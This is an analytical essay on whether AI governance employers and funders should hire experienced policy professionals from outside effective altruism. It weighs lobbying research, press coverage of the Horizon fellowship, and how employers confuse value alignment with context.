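# Recruiting Experienced Policy Professionals into AI Governance from Outside Effective Altruism

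## Who hires for AI governance work and what the advice says

AI governance is work on the laws, standards, institutions and company rules that shape how people build and use advanced AI. Many of the organisations that do this work, and most of their philanthropic funders, grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to find out what helps others most and then do it. They also hired largely from that movement. Some people in and around the field now advise them to recruit from legislatures, government agencies, campaigns and established think tanks, where staff know a great deal about making policy but may have had no contact with EA. The evidence on this advice is limited and mostly American. It consists of job advertisements, a few small interview studies, one count of staff and some press coverage.

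### The work and the employers

The daily work of AI governance jobs varies widely. Policy researchers work out what a government or company should do. When GovAI, a research organisation, announced its policy team, it gave examples of this work. Staff might start from a desirable outcome, such as effective international treaties on AI, and reason back to recommendations. Or they might take a possible event, such as an American investment in AI on the scale of the Apollo programme, and ask how to prepare for it now. Other staff turn ideas into briefings, technical guidelines or bills. Advocates take these documents to legislators and their aides and try to persuade them. Some people go into government, often through a policy fellowship, a fixed-term programme that trains people for policy work and may place them in an office. *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career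 in Federal Government* (Binghamton University, 2026) lists the Department of Commerce, the Department of State and the Senate Commerce Committee among one fellowship's past placements.

Grantmakers evaluate and recommend grants at a foundation or fund. Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker who posts as lukeprog, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that his team responds to incoming proposals, renews past grants, and creates new organisations by spotting a gap, recruiting a founder and helping the project start. He expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year, so a hiring decision at a funder affects many other people's jobs.

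Muehlhauser's employer, Coefficient Giving, is the largest funder in the field. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. It says it has directed over $5 billion in grants since 2014, across causes that also include global health and farm animal welfare. Muehlhauser expected its main funding partner alone to provide about $1 billion for AI in 2026. Longview Philanthropy, founded in 2018, advises large donors. Its 2026 job notice, *Business Operations Analyst/Associate*, gave its staff as about 25 and its target for the year as about $200 million. Longview expected to be the second-largest AI safety grantmaker, according to the same notice.

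Three other organisations train people for the field. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit, prepares people with technical knowledge for posts in the federal government and at think tanks. Open Philanthropy incubated Horizon's fellowship. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is a nonpartisan think tank that says it works on frontier security, the governance of computing power, and international strategy and China. GovAI, which also does research, has staff in Britain, the United States and the European Union and runs fellowships in London and Washington.

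Many early hires came through effective altruism (EA), largely because effective altruists took existential risk from AI seriously when few employers had a budget for the subject. (An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.) Open Philanthropy has made AI grants since 2015. Anyone who wanted to work on the problem in those years had good reason to meet the people funding it, and small organisations that hired from the same circle got staff who already knew the arguments. Jobs still appear in EA channels. In June 2026, Longview's opening for a Washington-based grantmaker in US AI policy was listed on the EA movement's *Opportunities Board*. This explanation is an inference from who funded the work and where they advertised, since nobody seems to have counted the early staff by the route they took.

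### Who counts as an outsider

Here, a *mainstream policy professional* is someone with several years of paid work in government, legislative offices, campaigns, advocacy or established think tanks, gained outside EA networks. An *EA-adjacent candidate* is someone who comes to the job through EA groups, fellowships, employers or friendships, whether or not they accept the label "effective altruist". One person can be both, because the first term describes work history and the second describes the route to the job.

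A Senate aide with six years on Capitol Hill might join an EA group and hear there about a job at a think tank. She would bring mainstream experience through an EA-adjacent route. Hiring her would solve the think tank's problem if it has no one who knows how a committee works, but would help less if the problem is that all its staff already know one another.

An EA member with ten years in a federal agency also counts as both if the agency hired him in the ordinary way and he learned the work from colleagues with no tie to the movement. Someone whose only government experience is a two-year placement in a congressional office, funded by EA donors, counts as EA-adjacent only, because that experience, though real, is short and came through the network.

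Some careers are easy to classify. According to their staff biographies at Coefficient Giving, Melanie Harris joined in April 2025 after more than seven years in government, including the White House budget office and the House Armed Services Committee, and Zachary Atran joined in March 2026 from the office of Congressman Ted Lieu. Neither biography lists an EA employer or fellowship, though a biography would not show friendships. Yvette Bourcicot worked in national security and technology policy for more than two decades, most recently as a senior civilian official of the US Army, before becoming a fellow at IAPS. She is clearly a mainstream professional, but she entered AI policy through a programme that the field built for newcomers.

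Employers who hesitate to hire experienced policy professionals from outside effective altruism may be worried about *value alignment* or *context*. In hiring, value alignment means how far a candidate shares the employer's goals, here mainly reducing severe risks from AI. (The phrase also names the separate technical problem of aligning AI systems.) Context means knowledge of the arguments about AI risk and of the organisations and people involved, which a candidate can lack even while fully sharing the employer's goals.

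### The advice to funders

Horizon, IAPS and GovAI do not appear to have stated, as a general rule, that AI governance employers should hire mainstream policy professionals, nor does any named grantmaker. The people who do say something similar combine three claims: that funders should hire outsiders as grantmakers, that think tanks and advocacy groups should hire them, and that training programmes should draw on a wider pool. These claims are better considered separately, because one can accept any of them and reject the others.

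In 2025 the executive director of an American advocacy group told five large AI safety funders to hire as many full-time experts in political advocacy as they could. He defined an expert as someone with the equivalent of several years of full-time work in politics or government after college, including at least one job that involved persuading people to adopt a political position. He considered people with two to four years of advocacy borderline, and he did not count research on AI governance, even at a think tank in Washington.

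His test is narrower than "mainstream policy professional". An analyst with fifteen years at an established think tank is mainstream, but she would fail it if she had only written reports.

He also answered the objection that funders can call an expert when they need one. He had heard in private conversations that many of the people they called were first-time congressional fellows who had only recently moved to Washington. Grantmakers who ignored a consultant also did not have to record why. He recommended at least two more advocacy hires at Open Philanthropy, one each at two smaller funds, and advertisements on the job boards that Capitol Hill staff read. He supported his case with a count of the funders' staff.

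He had a stake in the matter, because Open Philanthropy had recently declined to fund his group. He had also followed his own advice by hiring people with at least ten years of experience on Capitol Hill and regularly deferring to them, even though he had a law degree and had interned in the Senate.

The funders' statements are mixed on how much experience they want. By January 2025 Open Philanthropy was advertising for a policy adviser, ideally with a strong record of driving change at the federal level. But when a reader asked Muehlhauser in May 2026 whether grantmakers had to be senior, he said it depended on the role. Specialist and senior posts more or less required several years of work, he said, while generalist posts often suited people straight out of an undergraduate degree. He named four colleagues who had started during or soon after their studies and done well. He added that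 a team can take on only so many beginners before it needs experienced people to supervise them. This supports making some senior hires, but it doesn't settle whether they should come from Congress or from inside the field.

Muehlhauser also said that much of his team's success in creating new organisations had come from finding founders outside its immediate networks. This is only one grantmaker's report, but it suggests that the funder was already looking beyond its own circle for people to fund while it still hired some of its own generalists young.

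### The advice to think tanks and advocacy groups

Research and advocacy organisations wanted people who know government before the current debate began. In 2023 an interviewer asked a small number of people hiring at research organisations, think tanks and AI companies whom they wanted. All of them wanted staff for policy development, meaning work on concrete proposals for what governments or AI companies should do. Few candidates could do it, partly because the same person can seldom both judge whether a policy would be good on balance and work out in detail how a particular institution would carry it out.

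The same people thought experience in or near the relevant institution was very helpful, though not strictly necessary. Some complained that junior researchers tended to know too little about how governments make decisions in practice and to spend too much effort learning who was working on what in AI governance. Employers found this knowledge of the field easy to teach and gave it less weight than most other skills. The evidence is anecdotal, from a handful of interviews three years ago, but it counts against rejecting outsiders for research jobs solely because they lack context.

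In December 2023, the grantmaker Julian Hazell came close to giving this advice in *AI Governance Talent Profiles We'd Like to See*, which sketches twelve kinds of people he hoped would apply to Open Philanthropy for help in changing careers. One was "a policy professional who has spent years working in DC" with a record of influential policy changes, preferably with both parties. Another had ten or more years of professional experience of any kind and an interest in policy. The other ten included a chip engineer, an information security specialist, a biologist and an economist. Mainstream policy people were therefore only one of the many gaps Hazell described.

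The most general version of the advice came in 2026 from an effective altruist who had read that AI safety organisations could not find senior managers. The writer suggested that these organisations wanted experienced *effective altruists*, who are scarce because the movement is young. Good managers, the writer argued, seldom have time for a six-week course or the movement's long reading lists. They are used to recruiters approaching them and to learning a new subject after they start. The writer therefore recommended that organisations find people with the skills, interview them for ethical fit and enthusiasm for the cause, and let them learn the subject after hiring them.

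This applies to policy professionals only in part, because the post was about managers and did not cover Senate aides or agency lawyers. The post also kept shared goals as an important test for candidates and dropped only the requirement that they arrive with context.

Its point that senior people find jobs through acquaintances does seem to hold in Washington too. Horizon's published advice is for job-seekers, and Jarom Gordon (2026), in *How to make the most of your summer in DC*, told interns to focus on one-to-one conversations because the people they meet can alert them to openings. An AI governance group that only posts an advertisement will mostly hear from people who already follow it.

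### The case for wider training programmes

Asking fellowships to admit a broader range of people is the mildest form of the advice, since nobody has to give the fellows a permanent job. It is also the closest to what the training organisations have written. In *Talent Program Manager*, a job notice from autumn 2026, GovAI said that much of what the field needs most is experienced talent, including policy advisers, research supervisors and operations leads. It said these people "often lack AI governance context and a clear route in". The new manager would build those routes, perhaps starting with a programme for senior visitors.

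In *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*, as it stood in November 2026, IAPS was more reserved about policy or government experience, calling it "a strong plus" but not requiring it. IAPS mainly looked for good judgement and an aptitude for understanding AI's implications. The Horizon Institute for Public Service departed further from the advice when it recruited for its own staff in January 2026. It said it tested for aptitudes and skills, "not specific resume markers", and treated US policy experience as helpful but optional.

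### Policy people to AI, or technical people to policy

The hiring experience of Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, helps explain its position. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he recalled recruiting in 2019 for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. Many applicants knew the technology well but had never worked in policy, so hiring them was risky. It was "often easier to hire policy people" and teach them the basics of AI.

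Zwetsloot meant that as a complaint, though out of context it sounds like the advice to recruit outsiders. He thought it a loss that technical people could not get into policy work, and he set up Horizon to help them. Its fellows spent roughly ten weeks learning part-time how the policy world works, then matched with a host office or think tank and worked there for one or two years. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* likewise presents the organisation as a bridge between technical experts and a government short of expertise.

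Other programmes instead introduce people from government and other professions to AI policy. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, trains mid-career staff from Congress and the administration in AI policy, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* (2026). GovAI runs an eight-week, part-time course for graduate students and for professionals in fields such as national security, law and economics. IAPS suggests the applied track of its fellowship to people from government, among others, who want to apply their existing skills to AI policy.

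These programmes address different shortages. A congressional office that cannot judge technical claims needs to hire an engineer or train its staff, while an AI governance group with no experience of advancing legislation needs someone who has done it. When Horizon places a machine-learning researcher in the Senate, the government becomes better informed about AI, but the placement is not evidence of whether EA-linked employers have begun to hire from the Senate.

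## The arguments from expertise and credibility

An AI governance group could have two reasons to hire a former Senate aide. She knows how to do the work, and officials may trust her more than they would an effective altruist. Only the first reason would apply to an effective altruist with a long government career.

### The argument from expertise

The argument has four premises:

1. Success in policy work depends heavily on procedure, relationships and timing.
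2. People learn these mostly by doing the work.
3. Most candidates from EA networks have not done it, or not for long.
4. A policy professional can learn enough about AI faster than an AI specialist can learn policy.

If all four hold, an employer who needs policy results should prefer the policy professional, leaving aside whether the candidates share its goals.

Hardly anyone disputes that procedure, relationships and timing matter. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026) draws on five earlier posts to list useful skills for governance work, including knowing how agencies and regulations work, building relationships across party lines, sensing political timing and accepting partial wins. The list also includes technical knowledge, statistics and careful weighing of evidence, and most jobs need only some of these skills. It therefore supports having political skill somewhere on a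 team, but not necessarily in every job.

Zurek also wrote that employers often expect hands-on experience with government because some of the most desired skills are hard to learn by reading. But the experience Zurek was referring to was internships. Practice may well be necessary even if ten years of it is not. A summer in a congressional office can teach someone how a bill moves through committee, though probably not what changes when the other party takes control of the chamber.

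The evidence that EA-adjacent candidates lack this experience is thin. It consists mainly of the complaints about junior researchers in the 2023 interviews and the advocacy director's staffing count, which showed few people with political careers at the main funders. Zurek mentioned unpublished data suggesting a need for experienced political operators, but was less certain about governance than about any other part of the job market. Zurek also counted roughly 15 to 20 fellowships in the AI safety community that prepare people for policy work. As more people complete them, fewer junior candidates should lack policy experience. The claim will remain plausible for senior posts for some years, because fellowships don't provide a decade of government experience.

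Statements from employers such as Zwetsloot are most of the evidence that AI is quicker to learn than policy. Research on lobbying is also relevant, but less directly.

### Can funders judge political proposals?

The advocacy director who urged five funders to hire political experts applied the argument to grantmaking. Someone deciding whether to fund an advocacy campaign has to predict how politicians will behave. He thought that people with research backgrounds do this badly and favour research because they are comfortable with it and see its benefits more easily. He estimated that the funders made about three research grants for every advocacy grant.

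He thought the junior fellows whom grantmakers consulted, often through personal connections, were no substitute for experienced policy professionals. Junior fellows seldom hear the candid conversations in which powerful people reveal what they will do next. They have also seen few political situations, so an intern who has only watched a divided government may misjudge how Congress will act when one party controls both Congress and the White House. Grantmakers also have a reason to ignore a consultant who disagrees with their manager, since overruling the manager would cause them trouble at work and ignoring the consultant would not.

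This is a plausible account of how a funder could go wrong, but it is weaker as an explanation of what funders actually did. A funder that had already concluded that research mattered more would also hire researchers and make the same pattern of grants. Having people with political careers and people with research careers rate the same proposals would help separate the two explanations, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison. The director was a rejected applicant, and so not a neutral judge.

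An anonymous grantmaker in AI governance replied directly to Zurek, arguing that feedback in policy work is so weak and slow that even a full-time advocate learns little about which actions worked or whether a policy reduced existential risk. Advocates often disagree sharply about which of their own actions helped, as one would expect if experience taught them little. The grantmaker also gave two other reasons, which concern the scarcity and goals of senior candidates. The grantmaker, too, had a personal stake in the question, having started in grantmaking early in their career.

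Oddly, the director had already conceded much of this. He wrote that AI governance offers no rapid feedback because a catastrophe either happens or it doesn't, and once it happens it is too late to change course. He concluded that funders need political experts on staff because they won't learn of their mistakes from events in time to correct them.

The disagreement narrows once we specify what an advocate learns from experience. Although nobody may ever find out whether a particular law made catastrophe less likely, an advocate finds out within days whether an aide returns her call, and within months whether a sponsor keeps a promise or an amendment survives in committee. Ten years of this feedback should make her better at judging whether a campaign can get its bill introduced, but it gives her no special insight into whether the bill is worth passing. A funder has to answer both questions,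 and the grantmaker's objection is strong only against the claim that political experience answers the second.

Weak feedback lowers the value of experience, but it does not give an employer a reason to prefer a beginner. The grantmaker admitted that grantmakers are a step further from events than advocates are, so a young grantmaker learning on the job gets even less feedback than an advocate does.

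### What clients pay former congressional staff for

If people learn something valuable from years in government, those who sell that experience should earn more for it. Many former congressional aides sell theirs as lobbyists, and American disclosure law makes their revenue public. But former aides have both knowledge and contacts, and their revenue alone does not show whether clients are paying for the knowledge or the contacts.

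Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving door lobbyists*, separated the value of expertise from the value of connections by examining what happened when a lobbyist's former employer left the Senate. The lobbyist still knew as much about procedure but had lost a contact in power. Revenue fell immediately by 24% and stayed lower for a long time, and the fall was larger when the senator had been more senior. In an earlier article, *The Power of K Street* (2011), the same economists put the loss at $177,000 a year for a typical lobbyist's practice and found that it lasted at least three years. They also considered whether weaker aides had worked for senators whose careers were already fading, but revenue should then have declined gradually, rather than dropping sharply when the senator left.

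So clients do pay for contacts. The surviving three-quarters of revenue reflects the lobbyist's knowledge of procedure and of the subject, but also her reputation and all her other contacts, so it doesn't measure the value of knowledge alone. Lobbyists surveyed for a 1989 study, which Blanes i Vidal and colleagues cite, rated knowledge of policy and process above personal connections, though that is also the more flattering answer.

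Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014) studied the whole federal lobbying industry in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, using records on about 37,000 lobbyists active between 1999 and 2008. They classed lobbyists who had donated to a politician's campaign as connected to that politician, and those whose work was concentrated on a narrow range of issues as specialists. They then compared the fees on roughly 191,000 reports filed by outside lobbyists.

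| What the lobbyist or team had | Premium |
|---|---|
| A connection to a politician working on the issue (per report) | 8–10% |
| A specialist in the issue (per report) | 3–5% |
| At least five connections (per lobbyist) | 6–10% |
| Specialisation in an issue (per lobbyist) | None |
| Past work in the White House (per lobbyist) | 12–15% |
| Past work as an aide (per lobbyist) | None |

The figures per lobbyist come from a smaller group who had been active for at least six years and whom the economists could observe working in different teams. When a politician moved to a new committee, lobbyists connected to them became more likely to take up that committee's issues. When spending on an issue surged, non-specialists began lobbying on it, while specialists earned no more than before. Bertrand and colleagues suggested either that issue expertise is easy to acquire or hire, or that a lobbyist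 does not need much of it to win.

Both studies favour contacts over knowledge, but "knowledge" in the second one means knowledge of a subject such as health or defence. For an AI governance employer, the equivalent is knowing about AI. The results therefore give some indirect support to the premise that AI is the easier thing to pick up, and more support to the premise that relationships matter. They give much less support to the idea that time in Congress teaches valuable procedure. The nearest measure of that is past work as an aide, and with connections held constant it earned nothing extra. (A campaign donation is a crude measure of a relationship, so "held constant" is generous.)

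In *The revolving door* (2012), a summary of the research on senators' former staff, Draca described a large part of what makes these lobbyists attractive as perishable. An employer who recruits an aide for her access to one powerful senator may lose that access at the next election. By this reasoning, someone who has worked for several members, or on a committee's permanent staff, looks like a safer choice, though neither study tests that directly.

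A larger problem with these numbers is that they measure lobbying revenue, not policy success. A client may pay for a meeting, or for early warning of a bill, without changing any law. Draca acknowledged that he had no direct evidence that clients get a payback, though he thought they must believe they do. *Empirical Models of Lobbying*, a later review by Bombardini and Trebbi, still listed the effect of lobbying on which policies are chosen among the main unresolved issues. The studies also provide little evidence on whether contacts that help a company win a small change in a spending bill would help a non-profit pass a new law that large companies oppose.

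### The argument from credibility

Someone who doubts that outsiders know more could still want to hire them for their credibility. On this view, policymakers judge advice partly by its source and trust it less when the source has ties to EA, so hiring staff from outside the movement reduces that distrust.

The lobbying data support the claim about sources. Bertrand and colleagues found that about 17% of non-specialist lobbyists connected to a politician belonged to the opposite party, and that the share was about nine percentage points higher among specialists. Politicians deal mostly with their own side, but they cross party lines more readily for someone who knows the subject. This creates a tension between the two arguments, because the argument from expertise treats subject knowledge as easy to acquire, yet that knowledge seems to be what earns a hearing from the other side.

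Most of the evidence that EA ties lower trust comes from the press. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators leading work on AI legislation under then-Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that a focus on existential risk would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, saw a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic.

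Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". He said that Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular offices, and that fellows disagreed about those risks. Politico did find an August 2022 Open Philanthropy document saying that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. The document also said that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

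Two years later, the conservative Washington Examiner published a similar story, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* (2025). It focused on export controls on advanced chips, which many effective altruists support and some fellows had worked on. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, that its fellows and donors span the ideological spectrum and that host organisations direct the fellows' work. By the newspaper's count, Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

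These stories show that an EA connection attracts hostile coverage. But the evidence suggests that it did not make the offices themselves trust the fellows less. Offices of both parties accepted them, though this is weak evidence because Horizon paid the salaries and Congress is short of technical staff. The later job offers are stronger evidence. The Senate Commerce Committee hired its AI fellow full-time, and the Washington Examiner reported that many fellows receive such offers. An office that pays to keep a fellow after working with her for a year presumably trusts her.

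By September 2026, hostility to EA had reached the top of the executive branch. After several AI leaders called for slower development, the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, as Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from an ideology that was "pretty dystopian". David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, put organisations linked to EA in a "Doomer Industrial Complex". These attacks make it hard to deny that an EA label is a handicap with at least some officials. But the officials also opposed slowing AI down, and would probably do so even if the proposal came from a retired general with no ties to EA.

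### Whether outside hires would help

No study has compared how officials treat the same proposal from EA-adjacent and mainstream staff. In press coverage, reporters and critics link people and organisations to EA through funding at least as much as through careers. Politico included two established think tanks, the RAND Corporation and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), in the EA network because Open Philanthropy had given them grants. The only link it gave for Paul Scharre, the one CNAS researcher it named, was a grant for his work. If a grant is enough to place a researcher in the network, an organisation that hires ten former Senate aides but keeps the same funder will stay in it too.

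Government experience also did not stop people with closer ties to EA from being identified with it. Jason Matheny had worked on technology and national security in the Biden White House before he ran RAND, and Politico still described him as a luminary of the EA community. Disavowing EA does not always prevent this either. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, denies any link to it, yet eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) called him a key figure in the movement's early days.

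Some of the critics' demands have nothing to do with hiring. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the congressional ethics office, wanted full disclosure of who was behind the fellows. A group could meet that demand without changing its staff, and hiring only outsiders would not be enough to meet it.

Outside hires might do more good in private than in public. An aide who used to share an office with a new hire knows whether her word is reliable, and may not care who pays her. Lobbyists who once worked for a senator lose revenue when that senator leaves office, which suggests that access depends on particular people. If so, the credibility belongs to the individual, and her employer loses it when she leaves.

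The public does not seem to have taken its view of AI from the attacks on EA. In *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026), Nolan and Forlini wrote that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the administration's campaign began, and cited a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. But people can agree that AI is dangerous without trusting effective altruists. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026), Peter Singer, the philosopher who helped launch the movement, pointed to majority support among people familiar with its ideas, but such people may be unusually sympathetic. Even so, a group that wants to reach a worried public has less need to hide its origins than one that wants a meeting at the Pentagon.

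Former officials also have associations that can count against them. Many Americans dislike government staff becoming lobbyists, and Draca noted that this feeds the belief that a small elite runs the country. Party ties can also hurt former officials when the other party is in power. Bertrand and colleagues report that in the early 2000s Republican leaders backed a database of lobbyists' party affiliations and donations to steer access to their own side. Republican lobbyists' revenue advantage over Democratic ones reached about 30% in the first year of George W. Bush's second term, and it shrank when Democrats gained power.

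Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, while Trump remains president. A group that hired Republican staff to be heard in 2025 will still need them for the agencies and the White House, but Democrats will decide which bills get out of committee. The Pentagon's contempt for EA may do a group little harm with Democrats, but the movement also has critics on the left. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in The New Republic, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued that Silicon Valley's elite embraced it because it justified their hoarding of wealth. In 2023, Democratic senator Cory Booker attended a briefing on the harms of existing AI systems that civil rights and consumer groups held as a counterweight to the EA network. A recruit from one of those groups might do more for an EA-funded organisation's credibility with the new committee chairs than a former Pentagon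 official would.

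## Value alignment as a hiring criterion

An EA-funded organisation that hires someone from a civil rights group might get a hearing with the new committee chairs. It might also find two years later that the person has spent most of their time on biased hiring software and very little on catastrophic risks. Employers screen for value alignment to avoid this outcome, but they often test for something else instead.

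### Four things that recruiters confuse

One hypothetical candidate is a lawyer who has spent twelve years at a nuclear regulator. She has read two books about AI, thinks that preventing a catastrophe is the most useful thing she could do with the rest of her career, and would take a pay cut to do it. She shares the employer's goal but has little context. She doesn't know which organisations work on what, or that "takeoff speed" means how fast AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. She also has no connection to EA, and she may not fit the culture of a small AI safety group because she writes formal memos and dislikes putting percentages on guesses.

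An employer could turn her down for any of the last three reasons and sincerely believe that she was not value-aligned. An employer could also make the opposite mistake and hire a long-standing effective altruist who knows all the arguments and gets on with everyone, but who cares most about farm animals and wants the AI job because there is more money in AI.

*Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles (FBB #5)* (2025), by Gergő Gáspár, tries to explain why such lawyers get turned down. Gáspár had talked to dozens of experienced professionals at EA conferences. Typically, they had taken an introductory course, decided to change careers and applied for very selective jobs. Employers rejected them early and without feedback, sometimes for jobs more junior than their experience warranted. Gáspár thought that many had the skills but lacked context, or failed to show that they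 had it. One had applied to be chief of staff at Open Philanthropy and could not understand being rejected in the first round, but told him after going to an EA conference that they now understood.

Gáspár counts many things as context, including concepts, books, organisations, past volunteering, time spent on EA forums, and how the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major EA donor, affected the movement. A newcomer can read the books in a month, but past volunteering is closer to a record of membership, which reading cannot supply. The conference story is similarly ambiguous, because the applicant may have learned something there about AI risk or may simply have seen what sort of person gets hired.

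A hiring manager at a small AI governance group said that candidates did not need to know the community's language, people or events. They had to understand the idea of fast AI development, but did not need to know the phrase "takeoff speed". The manager did insist that candidates care about impact and take seriously both AI risk and "short-ish" timelines, meaning forecasts that very powerful AI will arrive fairly soon. But someone can badly want to prevent an AI catastrophe while expecting the danger to come later. An employer that treats a forecast as a value will therefore reject some people who share its aims.

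Culture also causes problems. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* had heard several people say they were told they were "too rigid and rule-bound" for the field. Attention to rules is much of what a regulator's lawyer has to offer. Another commenter, replying to Gáspár, complained of bias against older applicants and said that signalling alignment in practice also meant signalling left-leaning politics and atheism. A 50-year-old who had moved into the field disagreed, saying people had been receptive. These are only anecdotes, but an employer that wants Republican staff should check whether its interviews reward left-leaning or atheist views.

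### Why employers screen on goals

Shared goals still matter, because a policy job involves many choices that no supervisor checks. A policy director decides which bill to spend a month on, which clause to trade away and which meeting to skip. If she thinks job losses matter more than losing control of AI, she will prioritize job losses in many of these choices without disobeying anyone.

She may also be promoted to a job with even more discretion. Someone who had run an AI safety group in Australia and New Zealand said an employer could either hire an outsider and severely limit her prospects, or insist from the start on reasonable alignment and a grasp of strategy. Limited prospects might suit an accountant, but would suit few people with fifteen years in government, who could reasonably expect to run the organisation one day.

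BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* found that hiring managers from technical research, policy and communications accepted a strong record from outside the field in place of years in AI safety. But they wanted people who could explain in their own terms why the work mattered and, ideally, had made career choices to match. This was partly because their organisations had fewer than 50 staff and could not match the salaries of large technology companies. BlueDot concluded that the biggest barrier for capable newcomers was a lack of context. BlueDot has an interest in that conclusion, because it runs a free 30-hour course that teaches context.

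Gáspár gave a less flattering reason. For senior posts, he expected managers to prefer a less experienced candidate to a professional, often older than themselves, with whom they might have to argue about which AI risks matter most. Hiring to avoid such arguments would save time, but it would also make an organisation less likely to find out if its strategy is wrong.

The anonymous grantmaker who doubted that advocates learn much from weak feedback gave Zurek two further reasons why funders hire young people. One was that moving a senior AI safety person into grantmaking usually means losing a great deal of valuable work that person is already doing elsewhere in the field. This is a good reason not to poach the director of a think tank that the funder supports, but it does not apply to someone from the Senate or the Treasury, who was not working on AI safety. If anything, it is a reason to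 recruit from outside the field, since a funder that wants experience and cannot spare senior insiders has nowhere else to find it.

The grantmaker's other reason was that few candidates have everything the job requires, so funders usually have to choose between an inexperienced person who is aligned and an experienced one from outside the AI safety and EA communities. The outsiders do not always turn out well. The grantmaker argued that alignment and initiative do not depend on experience, so it is usually better to hire someone young and give them time to learn.

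This argument works only if experienced people who share the goal are too rare, or too hard to recognise, to be worth looking for. Zurek heard anecdotal reports of a similar problem in hiring for senior operations jobs, where the candidates were said to be mostly "well-aligned juniors or unaligned seniors". But if alignment does not depend on experience, some people with twenty years in government will have it. An employer that mistakes their lack of context for misalignment will reject them, and may then take those rejections as proof that such people don't exist.

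### What employers told two job-seekers

The most detailed evidence on how employers weigh these qualities comes from a small interview study published in 2026. Its two authors were trying to move into AI safety themselves, one from business operations and the other from technology leadership. They approached about 20 organisations and heard back from twelve. By publication, they had completed seven interviews, two of them with the same person, and received one written response. The participants were senior staff responsible for operations, finance or hiring, mostly at governance and field-building organisations.

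The authors asked how these people found candidates, how they judged fit and what did not carry over from other sectors. They then sorted the answers into themes, using AI for the first pass and checking the results by hand. They acknowledged that the sample was too small and that their own situation made them more likely to see a barrier. The jobs were in operations, organisation-building and research management, so the findings apply to policy jobs only by analogy.

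The participants disagreed about what to look for first. Some put alignment first, because an employee can pick up context on the job but an employer can do little about a lack of commitment. Others put competence first. They thought that anyone who applies for an AI safety job at current salaries has already shown some commitment, and that too much screening on alignment drives away strong candidates. Alignment was also getting harder to judge, because committed newcomers may not know the expected vocabulary and people who do know it may only be pretending to be committed.

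The argument from salaries is convincing for an engineer who leaves a large technology company, but weaker for policy staff. Congressional offices pay modestly, so an aide who moves to a well-funded think tank may get a raise.

Several participants said that a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks for most of these jobs, whereas professional judgement and outside relationships take years to build. Their best example was an organisation that hired a senior professional with no AI safety experience to deal with outside institutions. This person learned the context within weeks and, according to the employer, greatly improved the organisation's efficiency. This is only one case, and no participant described outside hires who had failed. Participants also disagreed about whether research managers need prior context, which one thought essential. An Open Philanthropy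 employee, speaking personally in reply to Gáspár, said that some senior jobs take much longer than a few weeks to learn. A grantmaker, for example, may have to know the strengths and weaknesses of competing strategies and who else is funding them.

The authors said that both camps' predictions were plausible and that nobody had tested either one systematically. They warned employers not to confuse context with alignment, but confused the two themselves when they wrote that the alignment-first view predicts poor decisions on the mission from people who lack context. That view should predict poor decisions from people who lack alignment, however much context they have. The competence-first view should predict that committed but inexperienced staff will do the ordinary work badly.

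Employers in the study largely agreed on giving candidates for operations jobs a sample of the work to do. A policy group could do the same by asking candidates which of two bills it should support with a limited budget, and how. The choice would reveal something about a candidate's priorities, and the plan would show whether she knows how a bill passes.

### The dispute over Horizon's fellows

Mikhail Samin, who runs a small AI safety fund and had once donated to Horizon, started a public argument about the alignment of Horizon's fellows. His short post on the forum LessWrong was titled *Horizon Institute for Public Service is not x-risk-pilled*, using slang for being convinced that existential risk is real and urgent. He wrote that many people in the field had not yet realised that "Horizon people" were not x-risk-pilled. He later added that some readers had reported different experiences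 with a minority of them.

When asked for his evidence, Samin said he had talked to many people, including fellows, staff and people who knew them. Another commenter said that one fellow they had spoken to a couple of years earlier did not care about existential risk. Someone else claimed that some fellows were actively making the problem worse, but did not name any. One more commenter shared Samin's impression but called the evidence for it weak.

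The main written evidence was a review by Michael Dickens, a donor, in *Where I Am Donating in 2024*. Dickens looked at the six accomplishments on Horizon's website that seemed relevant to AI. He judged three to be perhaps marginally useful for reducing existential risk, one irrelevant and two probably harmful, including an article arguing against worrying about existential risk at all. He put the chance that the world would be better off without Horizon at just 55%, and he had spent only an hour or two on each organisation. Published work is also a poor sample of what a fellow does in a Senate office, where most writing is published under someone else's name or not at all.

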